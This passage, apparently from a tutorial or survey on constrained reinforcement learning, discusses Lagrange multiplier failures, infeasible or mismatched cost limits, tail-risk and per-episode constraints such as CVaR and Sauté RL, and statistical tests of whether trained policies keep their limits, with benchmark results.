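The training curves show λ rising in a nearly straight line while cost stays flat above the limit. (If cost is still falling, λ may just need more time.) This growth does harm without lowering cost. At λ = 100, reward has almost no influence on a policy network's updates, so the agent may stop doing its task well even where the task incurs no cost. If the designer then raised the limit to a feasible value of 3, λ would need almost 1,000 more updates to fall back to 2.

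Before attributing the violation to the multiplier, an engineer can train a policy to minimise cost alone. If that policy's cost still exceeds the limit, the limit is probably unattainable, at least with this network and training method.

Kushwaha and Biron document such a case with simulated drones. Their constraint required each action to shrink a measure of tracking error by a fixed fraction, according to a model of the drone. On one task, no permitted action could do this in 54 to 67 percent of the states the drone visited after the start of training. The constraint was violated at every update after the warm-up period, and λ rose to about 15, where the leak held it. By the formula above, that corresponds to a violation 150 percent over the tolerance.

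Where the fixed fraction was impossible to meet, they then changed the target to the best result any permitted action could achieve, plus a little slack. The multiplier averaged at most 0.14 in each phase of training, and the average return rose from 166 to 186 out of a possible 250. Making the target achievable may not explain the whole gain, because the new target also changed the scale of the constraint.

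When several limits conflict, the designer has to decide which to relax. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) study this problem for policies that learn by copying an expert, in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*. Earlier work had shown that on an infeasible convex problem, the augmented Lagrangian method approaches the solution of the "closest feasible problem", which shifts the limits by the smallest amount that makes them attainable. In the robot example, the limit becomes 2 and the robot takes the long route every time.

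Andrews and colleagues add a ranking of the constraints by making the penalty on the less important one vanishingly small compared with the penalty on the more important one. They prove that the method then meets the important constraint exactly, provided that constraint is feasible on its own, and violates the other as little as possible. The proof assumes a convex problem, but training a neural network is not convex.

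The test used a simulated car that had to limit its acceleration and brake for pedestrians, who sometimes stepped out too close for gentle braking. The expert hit the pedestrian in 18 percent of trials. A policy that gave both constraints equal weight hit the pedestrian in 14 percent and also broke the acceleration limit. A policy that ranked pedestrian safety first had no collisions. A policy trained with only the acceleration limit had collisions in 31 percent of trials because it couldn't brake hard enough.

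Resilient constrained reinforcement learning, by Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, also handles limits that no policy can meet. The method trades off the reward gained by relaxing a limit against a penalty for doing so. Slater's condition then only has to hold for some relaxed limit.

With the costlier long route, each unit of relaxation beyond a limit of 2 adds 2 units of reward. If the penalty for relaxing the limit by u is u²/2, the marginal penalty reaches 2 at u = 2, so the limit settles at 3, up from 1, and the robot takes the short route half the time. With a steeper penalty of 2u², relaxation stops at the lowest feasible limit, 2, and the robot always takes the long route. The multiplier stays finite in both cases.

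The resulting policy still breaks the original limit. If a regulator set that limit, the designer can at most learn from the method how far out of reach the limit is.

### One cost in training, another in testing

Training often uses a different cost from the one measured in testing. For example, critics may learn from discounted costs while the limit applies to undiscounted totals. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) warns that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost it constrains.

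*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion. If a limit of d applies to an episode of N steps and costs are spread evenly, the matching discounted limit is

(d/N) · (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

For d = 25, N = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this is 2.5. Applying the limit of 25 directly to the discounted cost would permit about 250 units of cost per episode.

The conversion fails when costs come late. At γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent of its actual value. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the square at step 50 of each trip. Its cost of 4 then has a discounted value of 2.42, so a discounted limit of 1 allows the short route on 41 percent of trips, for an average true cost of 1.65 per trip. Updating λ with undiscounted totals, as PPO-Lagrangian usually does, makes λ respond to the true cost. But the critic still discounts late costs heavily, so λ may have to become very large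 before the policy changes.

*SaFormer* (2023) reports that every competing method failed to meet the limits when costs were switched from discounted to undiscounted. The comparison used offline training, where the agent learns from recorded data alone.

Randomness in the policy can cause a similar mismatch. Training usually samples actions from the policy, whereas many tests use only the most probable action. If the delivery robot's limit were 3, the best policy would take the short route on three trips in four. A test that used only the more probable route would cross the square on every trip, at a cost of 4. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this by computing their penalty on the deterministic action that the drone will use after training.

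### Training against a stricter limit

A common fix for a small, steady excess is to train against a lower limit than the real one. If the delivery robot's estimates are 20 percent low, a training limit of 0.8 brings its true cost to exactly 1. A lower limit can also offset a leak. It doesn't help when λ's cap is too low, since λ can't rise any further, and it moves an infeasible limit even further from what any policy can achieve.

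*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) proves that if every limit is tightened by a suitable margin κ, the final policy earns within ε of the best feasible reward and doesn't exceed the original limits. The number of samples needed grows like 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier guarantee of zero violation. Halving ε therefore takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 32.

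The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and requires a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. The final policy comes from averaging the occupancy measures over training, and this averaging has no simple equivalent for a neural network.

"Zero violation" here describes the finished policy, so the agent may still break the limit while it learns. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) addresses the harder problem of never breaking the limit, even during learning. It assumes that the agent starts with a policy known to be strictly within the limit, because the agent doesn't know at first which actions incur high costs.

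An unnecessary margin reduces reward. If the robot's estimates were correct, a training limit of 0.8 would lower its reward from 7 to 6.8. The multiplier is the limit's shadow price, so it gives the reward lost per unit of tightening before a margin is added. This rate never falls as the margin widens. Too large a margin can also make a feasible problem infeasible. If the long route had a cost of 0.9, the robot could meet a limit of 1 but not a training limit of 0.8.

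### Matching symptoms to causes

| Symptom once oscillation has stopped | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost is at the limit and λ is steady, but fresh episodes cost more | The critic underestimates cost | Compare the critic's estimate with the average of about 100 fresh episodes, discounted in the same way |
| Cost stays high while multipliers move, and the critic's error jumps with each change | One critic learns the mixed objective | Freeze the multipliers and see whether the critic's error falls, or train separate critics |
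| λ is flat at exactly its maximum and cost is over the limit | The cap is too low | Raise the cap tenfold and continue training |
| λ is steady below any cap, and measured cost is slightly over the limit | The multiplier leaks | Compare the excess, as a fraction of the limit, with ελ |
| λ rises in a straight line and cost is flat above the limit | No policy can meet the limit | Train on cost alone and see how low it gets |
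| Cost is at the limit in training but over it in tests | Training and testing use different costs | Score the same episodes both ways, then compare random with most probable actions |

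## When the average is within the limit and single episodes are not

In every failure so far, the policy exceeded its cost limit when training stopped. A run can also succeed and still produce an unsafe policy. The delivery robot's best policy meets its limit of 1 on average, but one trip in four has a cost of 4. Adjusting the multiplier can't help, because the policy already solves the problem as stated.

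The same thing can happen without a random choice of route. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained a simulated double pendulum on a task where lowering cost also lowers reward. A multiplier method and CPO both learned to pursue reward when starting from some positions and to avoid cost when starting from others. Their average cost met the limit, but some episodes looked like those of an agent trained with no limit.

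The designer therefore has to change the requirement. The table shows the robot's best policy under four requirements, each with a threshold of 1 per trip.

| Requirement | Largest share of trips by the short route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 7 |
| Cost above 1 on at most 10% of trips | 10% | 6.4 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of trips at most 1 | 2.5% | 6.1 |
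| Cost at most 1 on every trip | 0% | 6 |

### Limits on the tail

The second row is a chance constraint, which limits how often an episode goes over the threshold. With a suitable cost function, ordinary multiplier methods can enforce a similar requirement. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers episodes of T + 1 steps in which the chance of ever entering an unsafe state must be at most δ. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the limit is zero. The total cost of an episode is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the average total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the chance of having any, because it can't exceed the expected number.

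This version is stricter than the original requirement. A policy that spends 20 steps in an unsafe state in 1 percent of episodes has an expected count of 0.2, so it fails a limit of δ = 0.05 even though 99 percent of its episodes are safe. Discounting also weakens the guarantee slightly, but tightening the constraint a little restores it.

A chance constraint ignores how far an episode exceeds the limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, takes this into account. It is the average cost of the worst share β of episodes, and the cost at which that share begins is the value at risk. Under the robot's original policy, CVaR is 4 at β = 0.1 because the worst 10 percent of trips all cost 4. At β = 0.5, it is 2 because half of the trips in that share cost 4 and the other half cost 0. At β = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. Papers differ in how they use α. *Safe Distributional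 Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for the share in the tail, whereas *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses it for the confidence level, so 0.05 in one convention is 0.95 in the other.

For training, it helps to write CVaR as a minimum, where C is an episode's total cost:

CVaR = min over ν of [ν + (1/β) · average of max(0, C − ν)]

The algorithm learns ν along with the policy and the multiplier. Only cost above ν counts, and it is multiplied by 1/β. For the robot, with β = 0.1 and a limit of 1, the best ν is 0, so the constraint is equivalent to lowering the average limit from 1 to 0.1. The robot still takes the short route on one trip in forty, at a cost of 4 for that trip.

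It is also hard to estimate whether a policy meets a tail limit, because a batch of 16 episodes contains, on average, less than one episode from the worst 5 percent. In tests by Sootla and colleagues, a CVaR limit chosen to approximate safety in every episode failed on a robot-arm task. It did better on two navigation tasks, but a significant number of episodes still went over the limit.

### Showing the policy its remaining budget

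The strictest constraint in the table applies the limit to every episode. If an episode consists of several trips, the policy also needs as input how much of the limit it has already used.

Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day and has a daily cost budget of 10. Two short trips cost 8, which is within the budget, but three exceed it. If the robot takes the short route with probability one quarter on each trip, its daily reward averages 70 and its daily cost averages 10, but it exceeds the budget on 47 percent of days. A policy that is given neither the cost so far nor the trip number can keep every day within budget only by never taking the short route, for a reward of 60. A policy that is given the remaining budget can take the short route twice and then stop, for a reward of 68.

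Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z = d, and after each step

z ← (z − cost of this step)/γ

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget z to the discounted units of the next step. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty n replaces the reward on every remaining step. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with no multiplier, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. If n were infinite, a policy that solved the new problem and incurred only a finite total penalty would keep every episode within budget. A finite n only approximates this guarantee. In one test, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and more, probably for numerical reasons.

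Sootla and colleagues applied the method to PPO, SAC and TRPO (PPO's predecessor) on a pendulum task. All its test episodes stayed within budget, while the multiplier methods and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. On a Safety Gym task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. Without z in the state, the policy for the double pendulum left much of its budget unused and performed worse, as in the ten-trip example. Because the budget is an input, one policy can also work for many budgets. Policies trained on budgets drawn from 5 to 100 worked at 40 and 80 without retraining.

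The method's drawbacks are that each extra limit adds another input, learning may need more data than with a multiplier, and the agent can still break the limit during training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, address training violations with Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and raises it in stages. They had noticed that strict budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. One version uses a PI controller to move the budget along a preset schedule, and another learns when to raise, hold or lower it.

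On Safety Gym tasks, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 on a schedule while PID control adjusted the multiplier. This combination generally incurred less cost during training than PID control alone, for similar reward. It needs more training data, since the agent in effect learns a series of policies. Simmer also doesn't remove the initial burst of violations, and its designers see no way to do so without assuming more about the environment.

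### A separate multiplier for every state

An average limit also allows a policy to have a high expected cost from some starting states if its expected cost is low from others, as happened with the double pendulum. Suppose half of the delivery robot's trips start at a north depot and half at a south depot. The robot could take the short route through the square on half its trips from the north and none from the south, and its average cost would still be 1. A state-wise limit applies to the expected cost from each starting state, so the robot could take that route on at most a quarter of its trips from each depot.

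Each state s then needs its own multiplier λ(s), and the Lagrangian becomes

J_R − average over s of λ(s) · (V_C(s) − d)

where V_C(s) is the expected future cost from s. With a positive d, this is still an average over whatever happens after s, so one trip in four can still cost 4. Only d = 0 rules out unsafe states altogether.

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so a network has to learn the multiplier λ(s). *Feasible Actor-Critic* trains this network by gradient ascent and acknowledges that training oscillates. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains why a network is less stable than a single multiplier. Neighbouring states share parameters, so when the multiplier overshoots at a hazard, it also rises in the safe states nearby. When the policy changes and visits other states, the network may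 lose the penalties it learned for states that are still dangerous. A gradient step on the parameters also doesn't change λ(s) by the intended amount, because the size of the change depends on the network.

The paper's method, ALaM, turns the multiplier update into a regression problem. For each sampled state it computes the value the multiplier should take next,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

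where F(s) is the predicted violation from s and ρ is the strength of a quadratic penalty. It then fits the network to these targets in several small steps. Suppose a hazardous state should rise from 1 to 2 while a safe neighbour stays at 0, but a step that raises the first by 0.5 also raises the second by 0.4. Gradient ascent gets no signal to undo the second change if the neighbour's predicted violation is zero. With the targets held fixed, the next regression step pulls the neighbour back towards 0.

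The quadratic penalty comes from the augmented Lagrangian method. ALaM raises ρ by 1 percent, up to a maximum of 5, whenever violations are too large for ρ's current value.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ALaM combined with SAC had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods tested, and it oscillated much less than the network from *Feasible Actor-Critic*. Replacing regression with gradient ascent brought back some of the oscillation. As the robot's speed increased, the learned multipliers rose around obstacles, where the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside them, because the robot would leave sooner.

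These experiments limited the predicted discounted cost to 0.1 rather than zero. A cost of 0.1 is roughly a one-in-ten chance of one immediate unsafe step. The convergence proof assumes a convex problem and networks that fit their targets exactly, and neither assumption holds in the experiments.

### SteinGate: comparing whole batches of episodes

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks the distribution of episode costs without estimating its tail directly. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and counts anything above 1 as 1. It then compares the batch with a reference distribution, in which the designer specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may exceed the limit, and how the rest should be spread between 0 and 1.

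The discrepancy has three parts: any shortfall in zero-cost episodes, any excess of violations, and the mismatch in the costs between those extremes. For the last part, SteinGate uses the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which needs only the observed costs and the slope of the reference's log-density, so it doesn't have to fit a curve to rare events. Multiplying the total discrepancy by a weight and adding the risk under the reference gives an upper bound on the policy's risk. If the bound is acceptable, the next update improves reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost.

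With a limit of 25, clipping treats an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 500, so the check measures how often the policy breaks the limit but not by how much. The default reference is also cautious, with a middle part that averages 2/7 of the limit, or about 7 when the limit is 25.

Chemingui and colleagues built SteinGate on CPO and trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds. They also tested EVO, which models the tail with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large or small values. Each cell shows the share of episodes within the limit of 25 during the last fifth of training, then the average return of only those episodes.

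| Task | CPO | EVO | Sauté | Simmer | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.21 | 98.8%, 3.68 | 56.3%, 14.26 | 85.8%, 12.33 | 98.7%, 9.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.86 | 99.7%, 3.23 | 57.5%, 17.54 | 69.8%, 15.62 | 99.8%, 12.65 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.16 | 99.0%, 44.27 | 99.2%, 41.25 | 91.5%, 40.80 | 99.2%, 46.15 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.24 | 99.5%, 15.64 | 99.8%, 14.31 | 97.7%, 14.51 | 99.7%, 16.77 |

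On all four tasks, SteinGate kept about 99 percent of episodes within the limit and earned more reward than EVO. The paper says that it also consistently earned more than Sauté and Simmer, but its own figures show this only on the Circle tasks. On the Goal tasks, Sauté and Simmer earned more than SteinGate in the episodes that met the limit, but many of their episodes exceeded it. Sauté kept only 56 percent of episodes within the limit on PointGoal1, which shows that a trained network can fall far short of the guarantee of safety in every episode.

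The paper gives only training curves for PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and reports that their average cost stayed above the limit for long periods. But Belouadah and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on PointGoal, so the settings probably matter. Chemingui and colleagues used default settings for the standard methods. The share of episodes within the limit is also a harsh measure for CPO and the multiplier methods, because a policy with an average cost of exactly 25 can easily exceed 25 in half its episodes.

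### A limit of zero

Setting the average limit to zero seems to make this machinery unnecessary. If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if almost every episode has zero cost. A zero limit on the average is therefore equivalent to safety in every state, as He, Zhao and Liu (2023) point out in *AutoCost*.

When the limit is zero, no policy is strictly feasible, because cost can't be negative. This breaks Slater's condition, and there may be no finite best multiplier. Suppose the delivery robot can cut across a corner of the square, and a cut with an expected cost of x adds √x to its reward. At a multiplier of λ, the best cut has an expected cost of 1/(4λ²), which is 0.01 at λ = 5 and 0.0001 at λ = 50 but never reaches zero. The measured cost is also never below the limit, so the ordinary update can't lower λ, and a burst of violations early in training raises the penalty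 permanently.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily eliminate constraint violations. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs problems without strict feasibility in which no learning method can ensure zero violation. Each problem has only one safe policy, which depends on details of the environment that the agent has to estimate.

He et al. tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. Both brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither reached zero violations with a limit of zero, even after training had settled. They then tried negative limits. At −1, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward because it made only cost-reducing updates. PPO-Lagrangian did no better than it had with a limit of zero.

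Since lowering the limit didn't work for both methods, AutoCost adds a second cost that the agent incurs before it reaches a hazard. A network with 41 parameters computes this cost from the robot's distance sensors. An evolutionary search starts with 50 random versions of the network and trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each, so each generation takes 100 training runs. The search keeps the five versions that lead to the fewest violations and alters them at random to create the next 50.

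The winning network added a cost when the robot was close to a hazard, which amounts to a safety margin. With this extra cost, both methods reached zero observed violations with the Point robot on the original task and three new ones, though they earned less reward. Both also succeeded with the Car robot, but only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded with a four-legged robot. Setting the margin by hand at three times the original size also eliminated violations, but the reward was much lower.

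The training curves show why the extra cost helps. The sum of the two costs never reached zero, so both methods still exceeded the limit they were trained on, but only within the margin, where no real violation occurred. Zero violations in the test episodes doesn't guarantee zero violations in others. Where a single unsafe action is unacceptable, a separate check that can override the policy's actions is a more direct safeguard.

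### When an average limit is the right one

An average limit suits costs that accumulate over many episodes and do no particular harm in any one of them. Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot's cost measures tyre wear and the short route is rough. Over 10,000 trips, the one-in-four policy causes an expected 10,000 units of wear, with a standard deviation of about 173, less than 2 percent of the total. Forcing the cost of every trip to stay under 1 would lower the average reward from 7 to 6 without protecting anything.

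An average limit suits an electricity bill, but not a battery. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Energy left over from yesterday's trip can't help a car that is stranded today, so the limit has to apply to each trip. For latency, an average limit works if the typical response time is what matters, but a controller with a deadline for every response needs a limit on each one. For language models, the average is usually over prompts, so it can be low even when a few answers are very harmful.

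## Testing whether a trained policy keeps the limit

Whichever kind of limit a designer chooses, a training curve can't show whether the finished policy meets it. The curve mixes costs from a long series of policies, and only the last one goes into use. A proper test of that policy has six steps:

1. Fix the policy before looking at any test results.
2. Run it on fresh episodes, under the conditions of real use, and record each episode's cost and reward.
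3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the cost. The policy passes only if this bound is within the limit.
4. Repeat the training and the test with about ten random seeds.
5. Repeat everything at two or more cost limits.
6. Report the share of runs that broke the limit, along with the reward.

### Fixing the policy

The average cost of checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training) from late in training can be a poor guide to whether the final policy keeps the limit. Yan (2026), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, measured both checkpoint and final-policy costs for 12 combinations of task and cost limit, with three seeds each. In three combinations, one average was within the limit and the other was above it. On one task with a limit of 1.5, the last five checkpoints averaged 0.27, but the final policies averaged 2.17. On another task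 with a limit of 1, the checkpoints averaged 3.21 and the final policies 0.67. The two measurements used different test episodes, which may explain part of the difference.

Picking the checkpoint with the best test result is also misleading. Suppose 20 checkpoints of the delivery robot all take the short route on half their trips, which makes their average cost twice the limit. If each is tested on ten trips, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one appears to meet the limit. Yan avoids this by using the policy from the end of training. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses a checkpoint for each seed using ten episodes per check, but then tests it on 1,000 further episodes.

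Fresh episodes should also contain situations the agent didn't train on. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) drew the test scenarios for its driving experiments from the training pool, and it states that its results hold only for familiar scenarios.

### How many episodes an average needs

For n episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of s, the usual upper bound at 95 percent confidence is

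average cost + 1.645 · s/√n

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 test trips, each with a cost of 0 or 4, and the limit is 1. If it takes the short route on 18 trips, its average cost is 0.72 and the bound is 0.97, so it passes. With 19 short trips, the average is 0.76 and the bound is 1.02, so it fails. The formula is an approximation and is slightly lenient here. Under the exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, the robot passes with at most 17 short trips, an average cost of 0.68.

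The robot's best policy has a true cost of exactly 1, so it would nearly always fail. Such a failure means that the test is inconclusive, not that the policy is infeasible. With more trips, a policy can pass with an average cost closer to the limit. With 1,000 trips, an average of 0.91 is low enough. Training against a slightly stricter limit also helps. A policy with a true cost of 0.9 needs about 1,800 trips for an 80 percent chance of passing, while one with a true cost of 0.5 needs about 60.

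The formula fails when most of the cost comes from rare disasters. Suppose one trip in 200 costs 400 and the rest cost nothing. The true average is 2, but there is a 61 percent chance that 100 trips include no disaster, and the formula then gives a bound of zero. A safer bound uses the largest cost an episode can have, C:

average cost + C · √(ln 20/(2n))

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.49 to the average cost measured over 100 trips if each trip costs at most 4. The robot would therefore need a measured average of 0.51 or less to show that it keeps a limit of 1. On a benchmark task with 1,000 steps and a cost of up to 1 per step, the margin after 100 episodes is 122, which is too large to verify a limit of 25. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 60,000 episodes.

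### When a single violation counts

If the limit applies to every episode, the test has to bound the probability that an episode violates it. When n episodes contain no violations, the upper bound on that probability at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. It takes 59 episodes without a violation to show a violation rate of at most 5 percent, and about 3,000 to show a rate of at most 0.1 percent. If one episode contains a violation, showing the 0.1 percent rate takes about 4,700 episodes.

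An overall violation rate can hide one dangerous situation, so Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026, *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*) tested each trained policy separately in five simulated scenarios, with 200 new cases per scenario. With four or fewer violations in 200 cases, the upper bound on the violation rate stays under 5 percent. One comparison method met its budget on average but broke limits at almost four times the allowed rate in one scenario.

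A planner that always declines to act has a perfect safety record. It is impossible to tell from the violations alone whether it failed to find an acceptable plan or none exists, so a test report also needs to include the reward.

### How many training runs a method needs

Thousands of test episodes can establish that one policy is feasible, but they reveal little about what the same method would produce if training were repeated. The random seed determines the network's starting weights and the chance events in training, and runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different policies. Testing ten policies on 1,000 episodes each therefore gives only ten examples of what the method produces. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* bases its uncertainty estimates on training seeds for this reason. The proposed method had a lower average cost than PPO-Lagrangian for seven of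 ten seeds on the hardest driving task, but PPO-Lagrangian did better for all three seeds on the easiest.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, to measure how much extra seeds reduce uncertainty in the scores. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for the final scores. The interval's half-width averaged 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. Further seeds helped less, and on the hardest tasks the half-width was still about 30 percent with 20. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs had similar scores by chance.

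Averaging cost over seeds lets cautious runs offset unsafe ones. If seven runs end with a cost of 15 and three with a cost of 45, the average of 24 is under the usual limit of 25, but three of the ten policies exceed it. The share of runs over the limit shows how many policies fail, but it needs a confidence bound. If all ten runs meet the limit, up to 26 percent of future runs could still break it, at 95 percent confidence. If every run meets the limit, the bound is 63 percent with three runs and about 10 percent with 30, the number of seeds in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.

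### Three ways of setting the multiplier

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019 and found that simple multiplier methods were competitive with other safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They didn't study the multiplier itself, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues note in the March 2026 version of their study, now titled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

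They swept 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They also compared three ways of setting the multiplier, at two cost limits per task: fixing it at the best value from the sweep, adjusting it by the ordinary gradient update, and adjusting it by PID control. With ten seeds per configuration, the sweep and comparison took 2,480 training runs. The table shows the number of tasks on which average cost exceeded the limit.

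| Tasks and cost limit | Gradient update | PID control | Best fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four navigation tasks, limit 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Four navigation tasks, limit 25 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Four velocity tasks, limit 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Four velocity tasks, limit 400 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All 16 settings | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The gradient update broke the limit least often and never by more than 11 percent. PID's worst result was on PointGoal1, where its cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. Its return there was 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the gradient update, so a ranking by return alone would have put PID first even though it broke the limit. When the limit was 25, all three methods exceeded it on PointGoal1, with final costs of about 25.5 for the fixed multiplier and the gradient update and 30.8 for PID.

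Many of these results are close to the limit. Under a stricter test based on the published standard deviations, a setting passes only if an upper 95 percent bound on its average cost over seeds is within the limit. The gradient update then passes in 3 of the 16 settings, PID in 4 and the fixed multiplier in 7. The gradient update does worse because it tends to settle just under the limit, where a little noise can push the upper bound over it. The fixed multiplier often ends far below the limit, sometimes with a policy that does the task badly. On the Ant velocity task with a limit of 25, its cost was 0.5 and its average return was −2,602, while the other two methods averaged more than 3,300.

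Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off. That setting may have been too slow for PointGoal1. At an excess of 17.5, the integral term would raise the multiplier from 1 to about 4 over the whole run, below the best fixed value of 4.67. The result is weak evidence against PID in general, especially since Stooke and colleagues found in 2020 that PID control improved costs and made the method less sensitive to its settings.

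The costs are also averages over the last 5 percent of training, or nearly 90 rounds of updates, so a run that oscillated around the limit could look feasible. The results table gives means and standard deviations, not the share of runs over the limit. For PID on PointButton1, the mean cost was 24.9, just under the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 8.4, so roughly half the runs probably exceeded the limit.

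### Return-cost frontiers

Each fixed multiplier in the sweep produces one average cost and one average return. Plotting all 25 pairs traces a return-cost frontier, which approximates the highest return available at each cost. Its slope is the limit's shadow price, so tightening the limit reduces return more where the frontier is steeper.

The frontier's shape differs between tasks. On PointCircle1, it is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. On PointButton1, it is close to a straight line. On the Hopper velocity task, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again. The true frontier can't get steeper as the limit rises, because the best reward is a concave function of the limit. The Hopper curve therefore partly reflects what PPO was able to learn, or the smoothing of noisy results. A small trial with SAC on PointCircle1, using five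 seeds, also produced a different frontier from PPO's.

A comparison at a single limit shows only one point on such a curve. On the navigation tasks, at a limit of 25, PID went over the limit on one task and the gradient update on three. At a limit of 10, the ranking reversed, with PID over on three tasks and the gradient update on none. The slope of the curve also affects how much reward a policy loses by being too cautious. On PointCircle1 at a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier used less than a fifth of the allowed cost, while PID used nearly all of it, but the fixed multiplier's reward was only 2 percent lower.

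Spoor and colleagues recommend at least one limit from a steep part of each frontier and one from a flatter part:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper velocity | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant velocity | 5, 400 |

The customary limit of 25 isn't on the list for any task.

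Testing at several limits can also reveal that a method doesn't respond to the limit at all. In Yan's experiments, a method that switches between reward steps and cost steps ended a parking task with the same cost, 91.98, at limits of 1, 1.5 and 2. Yan's explanation is that such methods take the same step under every limit while their estimated cost is above all of them. PPO-Lagrangian did respond when Tomilin and colleagues tested it at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the score much more than loosening it to 35 raised it, as expected with a concave frontier.

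### Safer in training, safer at the end

Results for PID control also depend on which part of training a study measures. Spoor and colleagues measured only the end, whereas OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of all episodes over 10 million training steps, on four tasks with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian earned high rewards, but its costs swung widely, and PID control markedly reduced the extremes. The comparison leaves out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may include the worst violations.

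When Tomilin and colleagues trained policies on the easiest version of each task, PID control exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either of them exceeded it. They also tested the final policies from eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, running each policy for 128 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost under 25 in 23 of the 24 cases and PID control in 19, with most of PID control's failures at the middle level. But PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two cases. P3O, which gradually increases its penalty, did so in eight and was safe in about 17.

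Such rankings can depend on settings unrelated to safety. On one task, reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and P3O from 25–34 to about 81. This moved them from behind FOCOPS to ahead of it.

### Operations problems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built nine environments from industrial planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant or deciding which power generators to run. Many decisions in these environments are discrete, and a small change in one action can make a later one impossible. In the main comparison, they tested eight algorithms on eight problems, with a cost limit of 25 and ten test episodes each. The algorithms met the limit in only 22 of the 64 combinations.

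TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to TRPO, did best, meeting the limit on five problems. CPO met it on four. The multiplier versions of SAC and DDPG, which both use replayed data, met it on two problems and one problem, respectively. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that replayed data from older policies distorted the cost estimates, which is consistent with the underestimation that Wu and colleagues measured.

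No algorithm met the limit on the blending problem or on either of the two plant-scheduling problems, where the lowest costs were 180, 71 and 71. The lowest cost on an additional problem, production planning for an air separation plant, was 11,748. The problems are deterministic, and a conventional optimisation solver can find the best plan while enforcing every constraint, so the limits were possible to meet.

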